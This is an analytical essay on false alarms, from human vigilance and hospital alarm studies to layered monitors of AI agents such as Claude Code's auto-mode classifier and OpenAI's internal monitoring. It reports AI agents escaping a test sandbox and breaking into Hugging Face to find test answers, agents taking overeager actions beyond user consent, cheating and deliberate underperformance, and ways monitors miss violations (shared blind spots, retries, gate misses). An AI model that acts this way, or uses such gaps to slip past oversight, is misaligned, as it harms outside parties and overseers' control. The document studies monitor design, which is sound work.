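The two imperfect alarms were each right in 60% of trials, but false alarms slowed people much more than misses did. Like a sound check, the third alarm flagged every failure, yet students who had it took more than twice as long to report a failure as students with no alarm. In trials where an alarm correctly sounded, they took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. The difference is very large, about 1.8 standard deviations, but the estimate is imprecise because each group had only eight people.

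The false alarms mainly slowed these students down and led them to report failures that had not occurred. The students wrongly confirmed 35% of the false alarms, which accounts for most of their loss of accuracy. They rarely ignored a real failure, confirming 93% of the true alarms, compared with 96% in the group with the perfect alarm. The conditions were favourable, because failures occurred in half of the trials and the students could check the gauge.

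Dixon and colleagues also distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (getting on with other work when it is silent). In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance. The students knew which kind of error their alarm made, so those with the third alarm could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their joystick errors before any alarm were about twice as large as those of students with the perfect alarm or no alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge.

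The researchers suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system, even when no alarm sounds. But the third alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and the perfect one in only 40, so some of the harm may have come from the number of interruptions, or from students looking at the gauge early because they expected an alarm soon.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reports the same drop in compliance among student pilots, but a different effect on their other work. Researchers varied the threshold of an alert for nearby aircraft while the pilots performed a task similar to flying. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less but did better at the flying task. One possible reason is that an alert that rarely misses anything lets a pilot stop looking for other aircraft. It is fairly well established that false alarms reduce compliance, but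 their effect on a person's other work seems to depend on the task.

### False alarms that people can understand

A person who can see why an alarm went off may lose less trust when it turns out to be false. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this with 64 drivers in a simulator. They randomly assigned each driver to one of three collision warning systems or to none. The accurate system gave five warnings during the drive, all justified. The other two gave the same five warnings and 12 more that required no action, so both had a precision of 29%.

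One of these systems gave its 12 extra warnings at random, and the other gave them when another vehicle did something that could have become dangerous but didn't, such as edging into the driver's lane. The researchers call the second kind "unnecessary" alarms. These warnings are false alarms if the property being checked is "the driver will crash without acting".

| | Accurate system | Random false alarms | Understandable false alarms |
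|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Braked after an extra warning | – | 35% | 82% |

In four later situations that did require action, drivers who had received random false alarms slowed down less and had to swerve more often than drivers with the accurate system. Drivers who had received understandable false alarms braked more often than those with the accurate system. The two imperfect systems had the same precision, so precision can't explain why drivers responded differently to them.

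Trust may be only part of the explanation, because the understandable alarms came with real traffic, so those drivers had practised braking after a warning 12 times. When a parked car suddenly pulled out at the end of the drive, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups, though each driver faced this only once. Collision warnings are also much rarer on real roads than in the simulator. Lees and Lee cite a road test with about one warning per 100 miles.

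The experiment also varied workload by having half of the drivers search for phrases on a touchscreen. This distraction did not change how much they trusted the warnings. Among distracted drivers, those with any of the three warning systems lifted their foot from the accelerator sooner than those with none. Even warnings that were wrong 71% of the time therefore helped drivers who weren't looking at the road.

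### Rare targets

People also miss rare things when there are no alarms to distrust. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did.

Some of these misses may be keypress errors. After hundreds of pictures with no target, people get used to pressing the "no" key and may press it just before they realise what they have seen. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people and let half of them correct their previous answer.

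| Pictures with a target | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Allowing corrections removed most of the effect. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity doesn't affect errors in searches that people can correct. That claim is stronger than their data support, because misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and a test with ten people per group could easily fail to show that such a rise is real. The experiment does separate rarity from time on task. Half the volunteers saw the rare targets first and half saw them last, and the order made no consistent difference.

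Later work mostly supports an effect of rarity on people's decisions. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell a target from other objects did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results. The analysis also left out more than half of the qualifying comparisons because the necessary data were missing.

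The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers at work seldom get such quick feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate how much rarity affects them. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report rare ones afterwards. An organisation that mixes known violations into its queue to measure its reviewers might therefore also keep them more alert. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn, and notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

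The frequency of each kind of target may matter as much as the overall frequency of targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items in baggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the same holds for people who review alarms, frequent alarms of a familiar kind won't prepare them for a rare kind of violation.

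### Time on task and wandering attention

Long periods of watching also cause misses. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Such signals last only a moment, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A nurse listening for alarms is more like Mackworth's volunteers, while someone reading a record of an AI agent's actions is more like a radiologist.

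People may miss rare targets partly because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the statistical models, rarity had little additional effect after accounting for mind wandering.

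The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence that rarity matters, because the researchers could assign people to rare or common targets but could not assign them to daydream, and because they relied on people's own reports. One of their analyses still found a separate effect of rarity, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity and daydreaming probably both contribute. If so, a long queue of false alarms could bore reviewers into missing violations, even if they fully trust the check.

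### Alarms in hospitals

Intensive care units have some of the highest alarm counts on record. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of 2,558,760 alarms from the monitors of 461 adults over 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but there were still 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

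Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Like the benign triggers in security centres, these alarms were correct but needed no response.

The study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. Drew and colleagues mention a patient who died in 2010 after repeated low heart rate alarms that no one on the unit recalled hearing. US government investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue, the medical term for becoming desensitised to alarms. A single case can't show whether false alarms, workload or something else was responsible.

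Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward were non-actionable, meaning they were false or needed no response. The more non-actionable alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to a new alarm.

This pattern is consistent with the cry-wolf effect but doesn't prove it, because nobody assigned the alarms at random. An unstable patient can set off many alarms and also create a lot of work, so a nurse who has heard more alarms may respond more slowly because they are busier. A nurse may also have good reason to finish another task first, for example if a loose sensor has already caused ten alarms that hour.

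Surveys don't settle whether more alarms cause more alarm fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in reported fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. But the study included only 70 nurses, and days worked are a crude measure of alarms heard. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but they have no agreed way to measure fatigue and no good evidence of how strong the link is.

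### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

Air traffic controllers also receive many false alarms, but the best field study of them found no cry-wolf effect. Their computers raise a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five US facilities, and 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with higher rates of false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond to it late, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often.

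The researchers found that controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. They watch the same aircraft on their own screens, so an alert isn't their only source of information. Many false alerts may also be easy for them to understand, for example when they know one of the aircraft is about to turn. By contrast, the airline crews described earlier, who were slow to respond to ground-proximity warnings, often couldn't see the ground.

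This is good evidence that experienced people can tolerate a fairly high share of false alarms, but with only five facilities, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. A precision of 53% is also far higher than that of the heart-rhythm alarms or many security tools, and the controllers might have behaved differently if nearly every alert had been false.

Some air traffic systems have much lower precision. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts at a West African centre over 11 months were false. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US en-route centres were nuisances. These estimates were based partly on how often and when controllers responded, so a real alert that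 a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance. They therefore can't be used to test for a cry-wolf effect.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

Some AI agents ask a person for permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. As a safety check, this flags nearly everything, so nearly every prompt is a false alarm, and the user has to notice the few that aren't.

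Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran even if the tester approved it.

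Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Because there were so many testers, the overall figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in the early and late groups, so the precision of those two figures is harder to judge.

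Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. They could still be reviewing carefully, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. Comparing refusal rates for ordinary and dangerous prompts is more informative. Users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts, and the testers refused 13.6% of dangerous ones, so people seem to notice some of the danger. After 50 prompts, the testers refused only 5% of dangerous ones, barely above the ordinary rate. The comparison is rough because the testers and the users are different people doing different work.

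When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more carefully than single commands. That may be true, but users can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. A typical plan also contains more to object to than a typical command, so users might reject plans more often even if they examined both equally carefully.

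Many users have reduced the number of prompts themselves:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow almost anything, such as any Python program.
- 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

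Fighter pilots also switched off collision warnings before Auto GCAS was introduced. Even if a check would miss very few violations when running, it can't catch any after people switch it off.

People who turn off the prompts may still oversee the agent. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, summarises earlier Anthropic data in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns rather than 5%. They may have moved from checking each action to watching the work as a whole. But part of the increase in interruptions could simply be because an agent that doesn't stop for permission does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt.

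### Problems with the tester study

The testers had less reason to be careful than real users. They worked in an environment set up for the study, so a bad command could not have destroyed their own files or exposed their employer's data. Some may have recognised the danger but approved the command anyway because they assumed the environment was disposable. If so, 13.6% would be too low an estimate for people working on their own code. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

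Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether the same few people would catch most dangerous commands or everyone would catch one occasionally. It also can't show whether people become more careful after catching one.

The fall from 17% to 5% is the result most relevant to false alarms, but it is also the hardest to interpret because Anthropic did not randomly assign some testers to see more prompts than others. Testers who reached 50 prompts had usually been working for longer, so time on task could explain the fall. They had also gone longer without seeing a dangerous command, so the rarity of such commands could explain it too. Or they may have been more inclined to approve commands from the start, since someone who approves everything immediately will get through more prompts.

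This last possibility could matter a lot. Suppose half of the testers read carefully and always have a 29% chance of catching a dangerous command, while the other half click quickly and always have a 5% chance. Early in the session, the average is 17%. If only the quick clickers reach 50 prompts, the average falls to 5% by that point, although nobody has become less careful. The real testers probably weren't divided so neatly, but the published figures don't rule out a large effect of this kind.

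Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to support a decision to replace most of the prompts with an automatic classifier. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, recalls that Cat Wu of Anthropic promised such evaluations at a conference the month before and said that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Anthropic chose the task, the commands and the comparisons to report. Its interest doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, and an outside company recorded the testers' decisions.

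scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports better results than the testers' from an unrelated online game in which people approved or refused an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, they caught about two-thirds of the threats, even though some prompts lacked the context needed to judge them. The players had no other work to do and knew they were looking for threats. The testers' worse results are therefore more likely due to differences in attention and expectation than to an inability to recognise dangerous commands, although the two tests used different commands.

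The tester study is good evidence that approving a prompt doesn't mean someone has reviewed it, at least when people are in the middle of a coding task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The description fits the testers' behaviour, but the study can't show that frequent prompts caused it. The testers might have approved most of the dangerous commands even if Claude Code had asked them only once an hour.

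Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to two groups, asking one to approve or reject every command and the other only one in twenty, and then showing both the same dangerous command after an hour. If the second group caught it more often, fewer prompts would be the cause. But the dangerous command would also be a larger share of the second group's prompts, so the result wouldn't show whether the first group did worse because they distrusted the prompts or because dangerous commands were rarer among them. A third group that reviewed every command but saw dangerous ones more often could help separate the two explanations.

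## How layered monitors of AI agents filter alarms

Anthropic reports that an automatic check called auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a test where testers approved most of them. A check that runs before every command has to be fast and use little compute, but such a check usually flags a lot of safe behaviour if it misses little. Developers of AI agents therefore build layered monitors, in which a fast first check passes its alarms to slower, more careful ones. People review only the alarms that remain, if they are involved at all. None of these checks is sound, however conservative the first one is, because they are learned detectors.

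### The error rates of two stages

Suppose stage one flags a share f₁ of safe cases and misses a share m₁ of violations. Stage two examines only the cases that stage one flagged. Of these, it flags a share f₂ of the safe cases again and wrongly dismisses a share m₂ of the violations. The whole pipeline raises an alarm only when both stages flag a case, so

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

false-negative rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂.

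The second formula can never give less than m₁, because stage two cannot recover a violation that stage one passed. Designers therefore tune stage one to miss as few violations as possible and accept many false alarms. Using two stages can still save a lot of computing. If stage one uses one unit of computing per case and flags 10% of cases, and stage two uses 20 units per flagged case, the average is 3 units per case, compared with 20 if stage two checked every case alone.

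The formulas are exact only if designers measure f₂ and m₂ on cases that stage one flagged. Testing each stage separately and multiplying the results assumes that the stages' errors are independent. The table shows what can happen with two detectors that each flag 10% of safe cases and miss 10% of violations.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm needs both: safe cases flagged | 1% | 10% |
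| Alarm needs both: violations missed | 19% | 10% |
| Alarm needs either: safe cases flagged | 19% | 10% |
| Alarm needs either: violations missed | 1% | 10% |

A second detector adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the first. Shared blind spots do the most harm when either detector can stop an action, because a designer who multiplies two 10% miss rates will expect 1% of violations to get through when 10% actually will. Two language models with similar training may well share blind spots.

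*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) shows how much a layered monitor depends on its first stage. That stage, called a gate, is a set of simple rules that need little computing. To save computing overall, the gate determines when to call a language model to audit the agent's actions. The model labels the actions benign, suspicious or malicious, and one malicious label or three suspicious ones count as an alarm.

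| | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor without a gate | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| With an untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| With a tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate halved the false alarms and cut the number of tokens by 69%, but the system caught fewer unsafe runs. With the untuned gate, the system lost more than half of its detections and false alarms rose slightly. That rise may be chance, since the percentages are consistent with a test set of 68 safe runs, in which case the rise is one extra false alarm.

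### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic first described auto mode in March 2026. Some actions skip its classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the user's project. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. The exemptions work like a first stage that uses even less compute, but the classifier cannot catch a harmful action that they let through.

In stage one, a language model decides whether to block the action. It outputs only yes or no, and its prompt tells it to err towards blocking. If the answer is yes, stage two runs the same model with almost the same prompt but has it reason before answering. The rules are also conservative because they treat anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised unless the user has approved it, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

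Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

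Stage two removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data leaks that stage one had caught.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Stage one's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. Anthropic found the 52 actions because an employee had refused each one or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier might miss more of those.

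Now suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. These are the expected results for a million actions, using Anthropic's rates:

| | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked, out of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| Safe actions blocked | 84,992 | 4,000 |
| Precision | 0.11% | 2.0% |

Precision rises about eighteenfold, but 98% of the blocks are still false alarms. The uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects precision, which would be 2.2% with a miss rate of 9% and 1.7% with a miss rate of 30%. But the number of dangerous actions that get through would rise from 9 to 30.

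Stage two removes about 7,800 false alarms for each extra dangerous action it lets through, so at this base rate it is worth adding only if a miss is less than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to correct this but found no version that did more good than harm. Adding a third stage would not help if it misjudged consent in the same way.

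The classifier's input also affects how often it misses dangerous actions and how often it raises false alarms. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Adding the agent's messages and the results made the classifier worse on the overeager actions.

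### When the agent can try again

After a false alarm in auto mode, the session continues. Claude receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task without working around the restriction. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore usually leads to a single retry. If every false alarm ended the session, and errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would end 55% of safe sessions with 200 classified actions.

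The best threshold changes when false alarms are cheap. Stage two removes 7,800 false alarms for each extra miss it causes. If a retry costs five cents, those false alarms would cost $390. Many deleted databases are worth more than that, so using stage one alone seems better.

False alarms become more disruptive as they accumulate. Auto mode stops and asks the user for help after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms would reach the limit of 20 after an average of about 235 classified actions with stage one alone, and about 5,000 with both stages.

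Repeated blocks of the same harmless action could bring the user in sooner. If the classifier blocked half of all retries after a false alarm, about one safe action in 1,000 would lead to three blocks in a row. Around 18% of safe 200-action sessions would then need the user to step in. When Claude Code runs unattended, reaching either limit ends the process.

Retries can also weaken the check. If a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of passing each time, it would have a 43% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The true figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to give similar answers about similar actions.

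The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce the same figure if sessions averaged about 26 classified actions. Gusto would have to examine a sample of the blocks to know whether they were useful.

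OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work for days. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something the user would not approve. It can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. The first version was "deliberately conservative", and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less. A pause delays the work more than a retry does, because the work waits until somebody looks. Pausing also relies on the judgement of a user who wants the task finished.

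When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and reviewers judged the remaining misses low in severity. Replaying known incidents can reveal misses, but not how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work.

### The August 2026 retest

Before making auto mode the default for many users, Anthropic hired the AI safety company Apollo Research to attack it. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work.

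Apollo retested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The test on unseen attacks is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. But the 7% isn't comparable with the earlier 17%, which came from actions Claude had taken in ordinary work, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use. Anthropic also gives no new false-positive rate. A classifier can catch more attacks by blocking more of everything, so the retest doesn't show whether the balance between misses and false alarms improved.

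Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that auto mode is safer, because users chose their own mode and might use auto mode for different work. False alarms could also explain the difference. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

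### OpenAI's four automated layers

Auto mode has to decide before an action runs. A company that monitors its own agents can also investigate at greater length while they work or afterwards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four automated layers in its internal system, followed by a human response:

- Layer 0: activation probes
- Layer 1: a model-based reviewer
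- Layer 2: an investigative agent
- Layer 3: automated investigation

It makes sense to run the probe before an investigation because the probe adds very little computing. It reads activity that the model produces anyway, while an investigation may involve searching through many files and other sessions.

Suppose four monitors run in sequence, each checking only the sessions flagged by the one before. The first checks a million sessions a day, of which 100 contain violations. Each monitor flags 95% of the violations it receives. The first also flags 5% of the safe sessions it receives, the second 10%, and the last two 20% each.

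| Sessions left after | Safe | Violations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 49,995 | 95 | 0.2% |
| Layer 1 | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| Layer 2 | 1,000 | 86 | 7.9% |
| Layer 3 | 200 | 81 | 29% |

People would review about 281 sessions a day instead of a million, and nearly a third would contain real violations. Each layer loses only one violation in 20, but together they lose 19 in 100. If the reviewers then dismissed one real alarm in six, as the security analysts in the earlier study did, only 68 of the original 100 violations would lead to any action.

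A model-based reviewer could not do this job alone. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested models as monitors on agent records that people had labelled. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of cases in which an agent cheated on a task or deliberately performed badly. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer models. The best caught nearly all of the cheating but only about 80% of the deliberate underperformance. If one session in 10,000 contains a violation, a monitor that catches 80% of violations at a false-positive rate of 5% will be correct in only 0.16% of its alarms.

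Later layers can be far more expensive. After a security breach at OpenAI in July 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research used AI to analyse about 1,300 agent transcripts and a large message board. Hall and Thompson report that the analysis cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. The transcripts were unusually long, but at that price, investigating every session that layer 0 flags in the invented example would cost $15 million a day.

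Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) that combining probes with a language model gave the best accuracy while using little compute. Their probes look for customers' attempts to misuse Gemini, not for misbehaviour by an agent. They also found that earlier probe designs trained on short inputs had trouble with long ones. This would matter even more for agents, whose records can be extremely long, and a violation that the probe misses never reaches the language model.

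### What a random sample can estimate

To find out what the first layer misses, somebody has to look at activity it did not flag. OpenAI says it evaluates the system partly by auditing current internal traffic. It also uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system.

A company can audit layer 0 by sending a random 5% of unflagged sessions to the later layers. In the invented example, this would add about 47,500 sessions a day, nearly doubling the work of layer 1. Layer 0 misses five violations a day, so the sample would include one about every four days. If a day's sample contained no violations, the company could be 95% confident only that layer 0 had missed fewer than about 60 that day.

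After 30 days, the company would have sampled about 1.4 million sessions, containing on average seven or eight violations that layer 0 missed. That is enough for a rough estimate of the overall miss rate, but not for separate estimates for each kind of violation, and a rare but catastrophic kind might not appear in the sample at all. The estimate also depends on the later layers detecting what layer 0 missed. If they miss the same violations, the audit will find none and the estimated miss rate will be too low.

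A monitor can be useful for estimating how common violations are even if most of its alarms are false. If it flags a share r of all sessions, and D and F are its detection and false-positive rates, the base rate is

p = (r − F) / (D − F).

For example, if a monitor flags 80% of sessions with violations, 5% of those without, and 8% of sessions overall, then about 4% of all sessions contain violations. Hall and Thompson similarly conclude that AI auditors seem very useful for measuring average behaviour, but not when it is vital to catch nearly every case.

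The formula stops working when violations are very rare. At a true base rate of one in 10,000, an error of 0.1 percentage points in F would change the estimate by about 13 times that rate. Carefully reviewing a random sample is better in such cases, although it takes far more work.

### What alert counts leave out

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI monitoring system in which a language model reviewed sessions, including the agent's reasoning, after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. In five months, the system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own red-teaming. It found no real case at the highest level of severity.

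That is about seven moderate alerts a day, from at least 67,000 sessions. A small team could investigate them all, so not every monitor of AI agents produces more false alarms than people can handle. But the count leaves out any less serious alerts and doesn't show how many violations the monitor missed. A company could get the same number from agents that rarely misbehave or from an alert threshold that is much too high.

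Planted attacks can distinguish between these possibilities. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes a process in which monitors flag transcripts, and human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. The first monitor's detection rate covers only the start of this process, so outsiders would also need to know how many test attacks reach a reviewer and how many of those the reviewer recognises. In the invented example, a company could truthfully report that each of its layers catches 95% of violations, although only 81% reach a person.

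### The 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in what was meant to be an isolated environment. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the tests. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, and around 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

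OpenAI had warnings for weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Jackson and Ford report that an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board in late May. OpenAI also saw models escaping the test environment that month and let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents compromised an internal store of software packages in early July and caused an outage. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

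The reported failures in the incident were missing coverage and poor escalation. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That monitor was not running on these tests. People also saw some of the early signs but didn't stop the evaluation. Earlier false alarms could have made them less concerned, a cry-wolf effect, but the reported facts don't show this. OpenAI's plans after the incident include wider monitoring and a more centralised incident response process.

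The prospect of false alarms may still have affected the decision whether to use a monitor. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack computers, so a monitor that looks for attacks will flag much of what they are meant to do. That makes monitoring such a test less attractive, although OpenAI says it disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

It also affects how much weight to give OpenAI's statement about its current monitor. An alert a day before the breach would have been valuable if the security team received few others, but if the monitor had also flagged every authorised attack, the team would have had to find the real one among them. OpenAI could check this by running the monitor on records of harmless hacking tests from the same weeks and counting the alerts.

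## What false alarms cost the users of AI models

When a company's internal monitor raises a false alarm, the company's own staff lose time, but they can change the threshold if this happens too often. AI companies also run misuse filters, which are meant to stop customers from using a model to build weapons or break into computers. These filters act before anyone investigates. If the request was harmless, the user bears the consequences and can't see or change the threshold, or tell how close the request came to passing.

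### How misuse filters work

A misuse filter is often a classifier that runs alongside the model. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, while an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained both kinds of classifier. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model then wrote many permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and the classifiers learned from these examples. When the researchers left out the permitted examples, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks, probably because they could not distinguish dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry.

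The output classifier estimates, after each word or part of a word, how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. It has to decide early because the system can't take back what the user has already read. A single high score stops the answer, so a long harmless answer has many chances to cause a false alarm. A later version averages the scores of neighbouring words so that one odd word doesn't block the rest of the answer.

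Like other learned detectors, these filters can miss violations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

A company can choose a filter's threshold, as with any detector, by weighing base rates and the harm from each kind of error. But it bears only part of the harm from false alarms and only part of the harm from misses, since a successful attack would mostly hurt outsiders. It is therefore unclear whether a company acting in its own interest would choose a filter that is too strict or too loose.

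### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

The first version that Sharma and colleagues tested refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. They designed this prototype to resist attack and accepted the false alarms. In a contest with prizes of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

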